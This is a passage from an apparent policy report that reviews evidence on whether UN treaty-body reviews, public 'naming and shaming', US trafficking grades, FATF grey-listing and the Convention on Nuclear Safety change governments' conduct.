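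The Committee against Torture has had better results with simplified reporting. It prepares its questions online, adopts them quickly at its ordinary sessions and is probably the only large committee keeping up with the procedure. One of its members said that simplified reporting had made discussions with governments more focused and practical. The general fall in reports coincided with the pandemic and growing queues, so it is not good evidence that the procedure discourages governments from reporting. But the procedure has plainly not been enough to overcome the effects of the pandemic and the queues.

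A representative of the racial discrimination committee wanted to abandon simplified reporting. The representative argued that the committee already tells a government what to put in its next report through its concluding observations, so a short list of new topics before the meeting is enough. In March 2026 the disability rights committee began piloting another shortcut for the poorest countries and small island states. It schedules a meeting as soon as a country's first report arrives, without sending written questions beforehand.

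A more ambitious reform is a fixed calendar. In 2022 the committee chairs agreed that each committee should examine every state once every eight years, with a shorter follow-up after four. A government would know its dates well in advance, as it does in the Universal Periodic Review. It would also gain less by not reporting, since a treaty body, unlike the Human Rights Council, can examine a state that has sent it nothing.

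The calendar would require nine committees to meet for a total of 117.7 weeks a year, a third more than they met in 2023, and states have not provided the money. UN staff calculated that the meeting time available in 2024 would have allowed a review only every 12 years, and later cuts have lengthened that to about 18. The committees have also rarely used their power to proceed without a report, doing so once in 2024 and 2025 combined.

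The UN also encourages governments to set up permanent units that collect data, write the reports and track recommendations, because a ministry that assembles a new team for each report loses much of what the team learned when its members move on. It helped 29 countries create or strengthen such units in 2022 and 2023, and trained officials from more than 100 countries. Governments submitted 223 overdue reports over the same two years.

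The training and the new units may have contributed to this, but the Secretary-General's report does not compare the countries that received help with similar ones that did not. The programme has since lost most of its funding, receiving as little as 13% of its allotted budget in 2025.

### Women's rights: campaigners, newspapers and parliaments

In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons (2018) found signs that reporting to the UN women's rights committee changes how governments behave. Reporting had a statistically significant positive effect on women's rights. They read all 621 reports that governments sent to the committee between 1982 and 2014, and graded how openly each report admitted failings in law and practice, whether it gave separate data for women and men, and how well it answered the committee's earlier concerns. They also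 traced each state's history of reporting and review.

They then looked for ways a meeting in Geneva might affect politics at home. Campaign groups submitted 1,026 shadow reports in response to 182 state reports between 2007 and 2014, an average of between five and six for each. About a third came from domestic groups, which can keep up the pressure after the committee has moved on to other countries.

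Creamer and Simmons also searched the main newspapers of fifteen Latin American countries. Coverage varied, but the review generally led to public discussion of women's rights. In Argentina, the government passed several reforms after the 2002 review and the 2004 follow-up, and legislators debating them often cited particular articles of the convention.

Such debates do not necessarily mean that women are better protected. Mexico's legislators mentioned the convention and the committee's recommendations more often than legislators elsewhere in the region, yet discrimination and violence against women remained a problem in the first twenty years after ratification.

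Governments also choose which advice to follow. Haglund, Hillebrecht and Read, in *International Human Rights Recommendations at Home*, tracked 2,559 recommendations and rulings on women's rights that 47 European states received between 2007 and 2016. These came from the women's rights committee, the Universal Periodic Review and the European Court of Human Rights. States fully complied with 1,005 of them, or 39%, and took no action on 788, or 31%. Most of the rest were partly carried out or not mentioned in later reports.

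The 39% figure may be too high, because the researchers relied mainly on governments' own reports. Even strong democracies refuse some advice. In 2009 the women's rights committee recommended that Denmark use job evaluations to reduce the pay gap between men and women. Denmark declined, replying that "discrimination is a minor problem".

### Torture: the effect of repeated reviews

The study of torture gives clearer effect sizes. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) followed 154 members of the UN torture convention from 1988 to 2014. Of these, 53 had gone through at least three full rounds of reporting and review.

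The researchers measured abuse with scores created by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, which cover killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention as well as torture. A higher score means better protection, zero is the average across all countries and years, and one point is one standard deviation. The scores also adjust for monitoring groups having become stricter over time, which can make a country look worse when its conduct has not changed.

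A single review was associated with a score 0.150 points higher two years later, an effect barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the analysis, not distinguishable at all. The effect of a longer history of reviews was clearer, with each additional review associated with a score about 0.235 points higher. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian figures from the leadership of the army and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution.

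Creamer and Simmons expected repeated reviews to matter because a committee's recommendations become more detailed from one review to the next, and a government finds it harder to abandon a promise it has repeated in public. They also argue that a review can help even if the government's report is evasive, because experts question it and campaign groups publish their own accounts.

*The Proof is in the Process* describes a similar process in business regulation. A US law required companies to disclose whether they bought certain minerals from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. Many early reports were almost useless because companies typically wrote that they could not tell who controlled the mines. But some firms then began tracing their supplies, and outside auditors learned to certify them. Companies that broke this law could face penalties, however, which is rarely true of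 governments that send poor reports to the UN.

The torture findings do not necessarily conflict with Schmidt's study of the Universal Periodic Review, which found no short-term effect on torture, because Creamer and Simmons also found little effect from a single review. The two studies also examine different procedures. Schmidt could rely on the lottery for review dates, but no lottery decides which states report to the Committee against Torture, so Creamer and Simmons had to deal with the possibility that reporting states already differed from the others.

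### Are reporting states simply more willing to improve?

A government that wants to stop torture may also be more willing to report on it. Reporting would then be associated with better conduct even if the committee had no influence. Creamer and Simmons tried to remove this bias by giving more weight to states whose behaviour was unexpected.

Suppose there are ten states with capable administrations and ten with weak ones. A review raises a state's score by 0.2 in both groups, but the capable states have better scores even without a review and are more likely to report.

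| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Capable states | 8 states, score 0.8 | 2 states, score 0.6 |
| Weak states | 2 states, score 0.2 | 8 states, score 0.0 |

The average score is 0.68 for the reviewed states and 0.12 for the others. Simply comparing these averages would give a review effect of 0.56, almost three times its true size.

To correct this, a researcher weights each state, reviewed or unreviewed, by one divided by its probability of ending up in that group. Weak states had a 20% chance of a review, so each reviewed weak state counts as five states. Capable states had an 80% chance, so each reviewed capable state counts as 1.25. Capable and weak states then count equally in both groups, the averages become 0.5 and 0.3, and the difference is the correct 0.2.

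Creamer and Simmons estimated these probabilities for each state in each year from its wealth, population, political system, openness with economic data, treaty memberships and earlier human rights score. They also used its history of reviews, its neighbours' reporting and whether it had a national human rights institution.

Weighting deals with another problem with repeated reviews. A review in 2000 might reduce torture by 2002, and that improvement might make the government more willing to report in 2004. An ordinary analysis that held the 2002 torture score constant would remove part of the first review's benefit from the estimate, while one that ignored the score would miss a reason for the second review. Weighting lets researchers account for that score without removing the benefit.

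But the method can only adjust for what researchers have measured. A new justice minister might both send the overdue report and start disciplining violent police officers, and the data would not include any measure of the minister's determination. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that their method does not fully solve this problem.

They therefore tested how large an unmeasured advantage would have to be to undermine the result. The effect of an additional review lost statistical significance once reviewed states had an unmeasured advantage of about 0.1 points. This is less than half the estimated effect, so a fairly modest difference in political will could leave the result in doubt.

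States that never reported began with better average scores than those that did, but states that reported at least moderately often later overtook them. Reporters were evidently not just the best-behaved countries, though they could still have been the ones most likely to improve. The comparison also groups states by how many reports they had sent by 2014. A state needs many years to complete three rounds, so the group with the most reports contains mainly long-standing members, which had more time to improve for any reason.

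The study suggests that repeated reviews probably help a little, at least where people are free to use them. Creamer and Simmons expect weaker effects in stable autocracies, where repression can outweigh whatever campaigners gain from a review. Their detailed evidence on how reviews affect domestic politics comes from Latin America, where they thought the process was most likely to work.

Their data also end in 2014, before the worst of the cash shortage. The benefits they describe depend on frequent reviews and active campaign groups, and both are now in decline. Amnesty International reports that 65 organisations took part in private briefings with the Committee against Torture in 2025, down from 111 in 2023. Campaign groups sent 94 participants to the Human Rights Committee in 2025, when the Committee lost a whole session, down from 220 in 2024. Written submissions have increased, but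 the groups have fewer chances to explain them or answer questions. At the present pace, a state would have one review in two decades instead of the five it would have on a four-year cycle, and few of the officials who made promises at one review would still be in office for the next.

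## Naming and shaming: when public criticism improves conduct and when it backfires

A treaty body may take years to reach a country, but campaign groups, newspapers and foreign governments can criticise its government at any time. Political scientists call public criticism meant to change a government's conduct "naming and shaming". It doesn't require the state to send a delegation or accept recommendations, so it is the main pressure left on a state that boycotts its review. Researchers disagree about whether it reduces abuse, does nothing or makes matters worse.

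### More political rights, but no less torture

In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) ran the first global statistical test, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. The study counted criticism from three sources: Amnesty International's press releases and background reports, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the old UN Commission on Human Rights. It scored each country from 0 to 3 for each year, according to how many of the three had criticised it.

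Hafner-Burton then looked at what governments did the following year, using two scales. One, from 0 to 8, measured "political terror", meaning killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The other, from 0 to 6, measured restrictions on political rights such as free elections. The analysis controlled for earlier abuse, democracy, wealth, population, war and membership of two human rights treaties.

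Terror did not fall after criticism from any of the three sources, and it rose slightly after criticism from Amnesty. Each additional critical source on the index was associated with an increase of 0.047 points in torture and 0.029 in disappearances, on scales from 0 to 2. A country that all three sources had criticised would therefore score slightly worse on torture, by about 0.14 points, than one that none had criticised.

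Political rights improved slowly and only slightly. In the main test, the change after one year was too small to distinguish from zero. After three years, restrictions on political rights were 0.07 points lower for each additional source of criticism. Neither democracies nor countries that had joined the treaties responded better than other countries.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some leaders want to improve but can change a law more easily than they can control police officers and prison guards. Others make a small concession, such as holding an election, and then terrorise voters to stay in power.

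Nigeria had leaders of both kinds. Sani Abacha, a general who seized power in 1993, jailed critics and hanged the novelist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners. Amnesty, the Western press and the UN condemned the government. Abacha responded with a book and video called *Not in Our Character* and held local elections, while his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from the polls. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, opened inquiries into past abuses and began to reorganise the police. But fighting between ethnic groups killed almost 1,000 people within a few months, and Obasanjo could not disarm the groups.

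Abacha had relied on terror from the start, so this case is weak evidence that criticism made the violence worse. Hafner-Burton also accepts that criticised governments might have been even more violent without the criticism.

### Pressure from several directions

Amanda Murdie and David Davis reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2012 study, which they summarise in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*. The study covers about 130 states from 1992 to 2004 and uses a database of Reuters news reports that records who did what to whom. One entry records that Human Rights Watch made a demand of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001.

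Murdie and Davis found that criticism from international human rights groups did not improve a government's conduct by itself. Conduct improved if many rights groups also worked inside the country, or if foreign governments, international organisations or individuals abroad joined in. The effect was largest when both conditions held. Pressure from abroad mattered more than local groups, and it could bring improvement even in countries without local groups.

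This is hard to reconcile with Hafner-Burton's results. The index in that study also measured whether several critics had spoken at once, yet torture increased as the index rose. Differences in the years and critics the two studies cover may explain part of the disagreement. Foreign governments may also prefer to join a campaign when they think the target is about to give way, in which case their support would coincide with improvements it did not cause.

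### Why criticism can look more harmful than it is

Critics often target governments whose conduct is getting worse. If an army seizes power in November, campaign groups might publish dozens of reports about the junta's arrests by the end of December. The country's abuse score for that year would still be fairly low because it mostly reflects the ten quiet months before the coup. The next year's score would cover twelve months of military rule and be much higher. In the data, a surge of criticism would precede a surge of torture, although the coup caused both.

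Hafner-Burton controlled for the previous year's abuse, but that does not solve this problem because that year's score was still low. Hafner-Burton therefore ran another test, which used only the part of the criticism that other factors could predict, such as the size of a country's army and how often its diplomats missed votes in the UN General Assembly. These factors were supposed to attract or deter criticism without affecting abuse directly. Army size is a doubtful choice, since governments can use soldiers against their own people. The factors also predicted criticism too weakly to give a reliable result for terror, and Hafner-Burton advises particular caution about that result.

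The worst offenders do not always attract the most criticism. Eleven countries had the worst possible terror score in 2000, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most. Britain and the United States were also among those ten. Researchers therefore cannot assume that more criticism means worse abuse and adjust their estimates accordingly.

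Monitors have also become stricter over time. Suppose a country's police torture 100 prisoners in 1985 and 100 in 2005. In 1985, monitors hear about 20 cases and count only those involving electric shocks. By 2005, they have more local contacts, hear about 70 cases and count severe beatings as well. The country's score gets worse although the police have not changed. If campaign groups also published more criticism over the same period, a researcher could wrongly conclude that criticism had increased torture.

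In 2014, Christopher Fariss, whose scores Creamer and Simmons used in their study of torture, proposed a correction to scores based on annual human rights reports. Fariss compared the reports with records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers compile later and update as evidence emerges. The corrected scores show that respect for these rights has improved over recent decades, a trend that the uncorrected scores did not show.

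Hafner-Burton used uncorrected scores but compared countries within the same year. This removes the effect of any tightening of standards that applies equally to every country. It does not correct for monitors looking harder at countries already in the news.

### Lost aid and lost exports

Governments may take criticism more seriously if it costs them money. Lebovic and Voeten found in *The Cost of Shame* (2009) that countries lost a good deal of aid from multilateral lenders, especially the World Bank, after the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned them. Aid from individual governments did not fall overall. Lebovic and Voeten argue that a UN resolution gave the lenders political cover to punish an abusive government.

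Individual donors may respond to public criticism of a state by changing who receives their money. *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* found that after UN criticism, Western donors sent more aid through non-governmental organisations, particularly when the media covered the abuse. The population might then receive as much help as before, but its government would control less of it.

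Criticism can also hurt trade. *Human Rights NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States* (2018) examined the years 1990 to 2008 and found that abuse hurt a country's exports more when rights groups drew more attention to it. Exports to countries with similarly bad records did not suffer, so criticism poses little threat to the exports of a country with enough such buyers.

These studies measure the penalty for abuse. Whether the penalty improved anyone's conduct is a separate question.

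### Annual grades for fighting human trafficking

Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report that grades governments' efforts against human trafficking from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 the department added a "watch list" between Tiers 2 and 3. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, tested whether the grades led governments to make trafficking a crime. They counted only laws that cover both sex and labour trafficking, protect men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years.

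From 2000 to 2011, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law in any given year as a similar country outside it. If 3% of unrated countries passed the law in a year, about 11% of comparable rated countries would do so. The grade a country received also affected how likely it was to pass the law.

| Grade | Share of all grades given | Likelihood of passing the law in a given year, compared with an unrated country |
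|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18% | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | About half | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 21% | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 11% | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

By the end of the period the report covered nearly every country, leaving few unrated ones for comparison, so the differences between grades are more informative. A country on the watch list was about two and a half times as likely to pass the law as one in Tier 2. When a country fell to the watch list or Tier 3 for the first time, its chance of passing the law roughly doubled by the third year.

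Kelley and Simmons suggest that a grade embarrasses the officials responsible, helps campaigners at home and alerts outsiders such as investors. It also lets anyone compare a country with its neighbours without reading a long report. (Blacklists of countries with weak money-laundering controls work in a similar way.) When the State Department moved Pakistan up from the watch list, Pakistan's interior ministry issued a press release crediting the minister and saying that the country's international stature had improved.

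The United States has also tied the grades to foreign aid since 2004, though it has waived most of the penalties. The threat of losing aid does not seem to explain the whole effect, because countries in the report were more likely to pass the law even if they received no American aid.

The State Department may have given bad grades to governments that were about to act anyway. It did put Jordan on the watch list to hurry along a law that had been under discussion for years. But Chile stayed in Tier 2 from 2004 until it passed its law in 2011, and Kelley and Simmons found no such general pattern. Countries with bad grades also tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made reform harder. Even so, Kelley and Simmons say their statistics cannot definitively establish causality.

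The study measures new laws rather than the amount of trafficking, so its result fits Hafner-Burton's observation that governments can change laws more easily than what happens in practice. A yearly grade for AI oversight might similarly lead governments to pass laws on testing and incident reports before they set up regulators able to enforce them.

### Why some governments defy their critics

Rochelle Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) extends the argument about friends and rivals in the Universal Periodic Review to public criticism in general. In a review of the book, Aloisi (2024) explains that a criticised government can comply, play down the abuse or openly defy its critics. Terman argues that the choice depends heavily on who is criticising. A government has more reason to listen to an ally than to a rival, and some rivals benefit if it refuses, because the refusal confirms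 the government's bad reputation.

Leaders also have to consider their own public. People resent foreigners telling them what to do, Terman told UChicago News, so a leader who stands firm gains support and one who gives in looks weak. Terman (2016), in *Backlash*, the doctoral thesis that preceded the book, lists three conditions that make defiance more likely:

- The critic and the government have weak economic, political or ideological ties.
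- The critic is biased or gets the facts wrong.
- The criticism insults the country instead of condemning a particular act.

Terman tested the public reaction in survey experiments with Americans. According to another review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Keen, 2025), respondents largely supported international human rights criticism until it targeted the United States. That criticism made them less willing to mobilise for human rights.

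Experiments like these avoid the problem that abusive governments attract more criticism, because the researcher decides who reads the criticism. But they measure public opinion, which a government may ignore. The United States is also an unusual target because few of its critics can put much pressure on it.

The book's case study of Iran concerns Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom a court sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. In 2010 and 2011, campaigners around the world demanded that Iran spare her, and several Western governments condemned the sentence. Iranian officials accused the West of spreading propaganda and pointed out that the United States also executes people. Terman concludes that the campaign led Iranian officials to defend stoning as essential to the country's religious authenticity and political independence.

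But Iran never stoned Ashtiani, and it released her in 2014. The campaign may have saved her life while making the law harder to repeal.

Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, signed a harsh law against homosexuality in 2014 after President Obama publicly threatened consequences. Andrew Mwenda, a prominent Ugandan journalist, believed that Museveni signed it because of the threat, but Museveni may have had other reasons to sign a law with strong support at home.

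Keen agrees with much of Terman's book but worries about what critics might do instead of shaming. Terman thinks that engaging with an adversary works better in the long run than isolating it. Keen replies that engagement can turn into complicity, as it did in Sri Lanka in 2008 and 2009. The government there was attacking Tamil rebels and civilians, and Western governments missed chances to challenge it over official "safe zones" that were plainly not safe. Keen also found that reluctance to criticise Sudan did serious damage during a famine in the late 1980s, and that public exposure eventually helped to end it. Sudan later moved away from the West, which lost influence there, but that loss seems acceptable given that exposure helped to end a famine.

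Keen is also concerned about what happens when critics add sanctions. A government can blame the sanctions for the country's hardship, and people who can get around them may profit. A researcher who looks only at the criticism could miss these effects.

Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, pays more attention to emotion than Terman, who concentrates on what leaders gain or lose. When outsiders condemn a local custom, people may hear contempt for their whole group. They become angry and fear for the group's independence and security. Religious leaders and other established elites can then present the custom as a tradition worth defending. On Snyder's account, even an ally could provoke a backlash if it sounded contemptuous.

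Snyder considers the evidence for shaming tenuous and thinks the outcry over the Trump administration's separation of asylum seekers' children from their parents had little effect. But Trump signed an order in June 2018 to keep families together, so this example may show public criticism working, at least when much of it comes from a government's own citizens.

### How common is backlash?

Examples of defiance are easy to find, but they do not show how common it is. *Testing for Negative Spillovers* (Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons, 2021) examines one supposed harm, which it calls counteraction, in which a government reduces the abuse its critics are watching and makes up for it with another kind. The leaders Hafner-Burton describes, who hold elections and terrorise voters, would be an example.

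Most studies of counteraction show only that one kind of abuse fell and another rose after outside pressure. Something else, such as an armed uprising, could have caused the increase. Strezhnev and colleagues re-examined two prominent findings and judged the evidence for counteraction weak in both.

Schmidt's lottery study, which largely avoids the selection problem, found no sign of backlash either. People in the countries under review searched Google more for human rights topics, so the lack of backlash wasn't simply because nobody noticed. There may still be exceptions, such as Equatorial Guinea, which reportedly responded to its review by arresting local LGBT activists. Campaigns and presidential threats are also less polite than reviews and might provoke a stronger reaction.

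The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviews 23 studies, two of them on mass atrocities and the rest on related outcomes such as the killing of civilians. The studies had mixed findings and provided little evidence about which factors made criticism effective.

Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, reads the literature more pessimistically and asks why governments keep criticising each other if it so often backfires. In two American survey experiments, respondents approved more of their government when they read that it had criticised an abusive country, even an ally. They also became slightly more tolerant of possible abuses in the United States. A government can therefore benefit from criticism that does nothing for the victims. Kim (2026), in *International and Domestic Determinants of Interstate Human Rights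 Shaming*, likewise finds that domestic politics helps explain why governments criticise each other, along with sincere commitment and different ideas of what human rights are.

On balance, the evidence suggests that criticism alone seldom reduces torture or killing within a few years. Backlash occurs, but nobody has shown that it is the usual result.

### When criticism has worked

Criticism is more likely to work when it asks for something a leader can do quickly. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the United States criticised Saudi Arabia, an ally, and the Saudi government released some political dissidents. Terman believes more reforms would have followed if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure instead of recognising the crown prince's immunity. That can't be tested, but governments in Schmidt's study also tended to free prisoners around the time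 their human rights records were reviewed.

Private talks can help a government give way to public criticism. Bassan-Nygate cites research by Myrick and Weinstein on an American campaign to free political prisoners, in which public criticism succeeded when diplomats combined it with secret negotiations. Such negotiations can allow a government to release someone without appearing to obey a foreign power.

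Local critics can tell outsiders whether a campaign is likely to help. In 2002, for example, Nigerian women's rights activists asked foreign campaigners to stop writing letters on behalf of Amina Lawal, whom a court had sentenced to stoning. The campaign had got facts wrong and stereotyped Muslims and Nigerians. The activists reported that letters with Western stamps had made some officials more determined to carry out the sentence.

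Critics may also get better results if they give credit for progress. *For better or worse* (Kahn-Nisser, 2020) found that human rights protection tended to improve after a mixture of criticism and praise, but to get worse after either one alone. Kahn-Nisser argues that a balanced assessment helps officials understand what they still have to do. But governments that have begun to reform are more likely to earn a mixed assessment, so the improvement may have started before the praise.

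The prospect of criticism can sometimes restrain a government before it acts. When the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group, rebelled in Mexico in 1994, the army soon surrounded them. The Mexican government had a long history of repression, but it chose to negotiate while journalists and campaigners around the world watched. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* attributes the government's restraint to the threat of public condemnation. Studies that look only at what governments do after criticism miss such cases, because a government that holds back gives its critics less to condemn.

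## Peer review of money-laundering controls and of nuclear safety

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income) and against the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A bad FATF evaluation can make it harder for a whole country to receive payments from abroad, whereas a bad human rights review rarely costs a government money. The Convention on Nuclear Safety provides for peer review of a hazardous technology but includes no penalties.

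### How FATF evaluates a country

The United States made money laundering a crime in the 1980s as part of its war on drugs. In a talk about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse explains that American officials soon saw that if foreign banks faced no similar rules, American banks would be at a disadvantage and criminals could use the foreign banks instead. In 1989 the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments therefore set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

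The Financial Action Task Force now has 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its standards to non-members. More than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its 40 Recommendations, although most had no part in writing them. The recommendations are not legally binding. Among other things, they call on governments to make money laundering a crime, to require banks to check who their customers are, and to punish banks that don't.

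The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and its regional bodies check countries' money-laundering controls through "mutual evaluations". Assessors, many of them officials from other member governments, study a country's laws and then visit to see how the system works. They draft a report, the members discuss it, and FATF publishes it.

Assessors grade each country's laws from "compliant" to "non-compliant" on each of the 40 Recommendations, and separately grade their effectiveness from high to low on 11 outcomes. A country might get a good legal mark for requiring banks to report suspicious payments, but a poor effectiveness mark if the banks report few or the police ignore the reports. On the ladder of outcomes, the legal marks measure implementation, and the effectiveness marks come closer to measuring compliance.

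A new round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. In October 2025 FATF members discussed its first reports, on Belgium and Malaysia. They adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026, and on Canada and Turkey in June. Countries now also receive a list of the main steps they must take within three years to make their controls more effective, according to FATF (2026) in *Outcomes FATF Plenary*.

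### How a public list puts pressure on governments

Countries on FATF's grey list have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to fix them. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 in June, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco in October. The black list contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to check dealings with Myanmar more carefully.

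A country with enough failing grades automatically becomes eligible for listing, but it first gets time to show progress. To leave the grey list, it must complete its plan, and assessors visit again to confirm that it has.

The grey list puts pressure on countries through banks, although it imposes no formal restrictions. Morse says banks paid nearly $2 billion in fines in 2021 for failures in their money-laundering controls. To avoid such fines, banks screen risky customers more closely. They treat a customer's country as one sign of risk, which FATF's list makes easy to judge. Payments involving a listed country therefore take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. The country's own banks then urge their government to pass the laws that would get the country off the list.

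Foreign bank lending to the Philippines changed little when FATF first put the country on its grey list, but it fell steeply after FATF threatened a worse listing. Filipinos abroad found it more expensive to send money home, and the companies that handled these transfers lobbied for reform.

### Did listing speed up new laws?

In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, shortly before FATF introduced its present system of lists. By 2015, more than 100 did.

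Morse compared countries that FATF listed with countries it did not. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt a strong law on terrorist financing. After 60 months, almost all listed countries had one, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries. Some unlisted countries with large economies, such as Germany and Brazil, acted more slowly than many listed ones.

Part of this gap may come from how FATF chooses countries. A country with a weak law is more likely to be listed, and improving the law helps it get off the list. Governments on the grey list have also promised to reform, so they may have been more willing than others from the start. But FATF gives countries time to act before listing them, so governments that were already about to pass a law could avoid being listed, which would leave the more reluctant ones on the list.

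Morse also found that listed countries acted fastest where cross-border banking was most important. This supports the explanation in Morse's earlier article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), that governments passed these laws because banks and investors made it costly not to. The evidence that listing changed laws is therefore much better than the Universal Periodic Review's counts of implemented recommendations, which had no comparable group of countries without recommendations.

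### How much foreign money do listed countries lose?

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used data on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed, to estimate how listing affects capital inflows, meaning foreign investment and loans. Inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing (uncertainty range 4.6% to 10.5%). For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that would be about $1.9 billion a quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 4% of GDP.

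A country might lose foreign money for other reasons, such as rising American interest rates. Kida and Paetzold therefore started with 2,842 possible control variables and used an algorithm to select those that best predicted either capital flows or listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with the selected variables held constant. This leaves researchers less freedom to pick the controls that suit them. But it can't correct for something missing from the data, such as a banking scandal that scares off investors and also draws FATF's attention.

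The estimate also depends on the period measured. The 7.6% figure covers three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it. When Kida and Paetzold used only one quarter on either side, the fall was 4.8%. Investors may have left before the listing because they expected it, or the country may already have been in trouble. Inflows began to recover within a year.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a newer study by the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect. It tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what investors had already done during the evaluation. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in developing countries and in economies open to trade and foreign capital. After a country left the list, it regained 40% to 70% of what it had lost. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks can cut a relationship faster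 than they can rebuild it.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether listing had any effect. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle, who found little effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. Lagarda and Verastegui add that the estimates depend on which countries researchers include and how they define a listing.

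Uncertainty about the cost does not necessarily weaken the evidence on laws. A finance minister who expects investors to leave may hurry a bill through parliament even if few would have left. But this influence could fade if governments learned that listing cost them less than they had feared.

### Better laws, weak results and unequal treatment

FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. FATF credits its own evaluations for the increase, though it had no comparison group to test this.

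Results in practice were much worse. Of the 120 countries assessed, 97% got low or moderate marks for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in banks and other businesses. Only 10% supervised these businesses effectively. About half had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them with substantial success. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

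Rich countries share this weakness. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of countries have largely or fully complied with the duty to make money laundering a crime. Yet wealthy countries were among the worst in experiments that tested whether banks screened their customers properly. WealthBriefing reports that the Basel Institute on Governance's 2024 index of money-laundering risk found a 12% improvement in legal compliance over ten years, while effectiveness declined.

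Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder, so researchers can't say whether the new laws have reduced it. Terrorist attacks are easier to count. Morse reports that countries had fewer and less deadly ones after adopting comprehensive laws on terrorist financing, but warns that governments worried enough to pass such a law were probably taking other measures too.

Critics also object to which countries are listed. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three members of the Global North (Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands) among the countries listed in 2025. FATF has since removed Bulgaria and Monaco. The United States, which has the world's largest financial system, has never been on the grey list, although Morse notes that leaked documents showed people using American trusts and property to hide money. FATF has suspended Russia's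 membership but has not put Russia on either list.

Some of this imbalance reflects real differences. Over 80% of FATF's members got good marks for understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19% of the countries that belong only to regional bodies. FATF has also listed some of its own members, including Greece and Turkey. But grades for the quality of controls do not measure how much money is laundered. Far less may be laundered in a small country with weak laws than in a large one with good laws, because far more money passes through the large one.

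The harm also falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Morse says that Caribbean countries where four or five international banks used to operate now have one each, which can charge more for its services. Vanuatu and Nauru had none for a while. Other banking rules contributed to this. FATF has told banks not to cut off whole countries, but it cannot control what they do.

Governments can also use FATF's standards to justify restricting campaign groups and charities. In December 2020, after FATF had criticised its controls, Turkey passed a law on the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also allowed the interior minister to suspend non-profit board members who faced terrorism charges. FATF put Turkey on the grey list ten months later anyway. In 2023, FATF revised its recommendation on non-profit groups to call for measures in proportion to the risk, and in June 2026 it changed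 another recommendation so that financial sanctions would not block humanitarian aid.

### A nuclear treaty without penalties

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is legally binding, unlike FATF's recommendations, but a government that breaks it faces no penalty. Diplomats adopted it at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. To make sure it would cover countries with working reactors, they required ratification by 22 states, including 17 with such a reactor, before it took effect (IAEA, *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994).

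The convention covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Its members promise to follow broad principles rather than detailed engineering rules. One such principle is keeping the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power.

Chernobyl had shown that an accident could contaminate countries far from the reactor. Governments still insisted that each state remain responsible for the safety of its own plants, and they did not want an international inspectorate. They also needed the countries with the most worrying reactors to join and speak openly about their problems, and penalties might have discouraged them. The IAEA therefore calls the treaty an "incentive" convention, meaning that it relies on the members' common interest in avoiding accidents.

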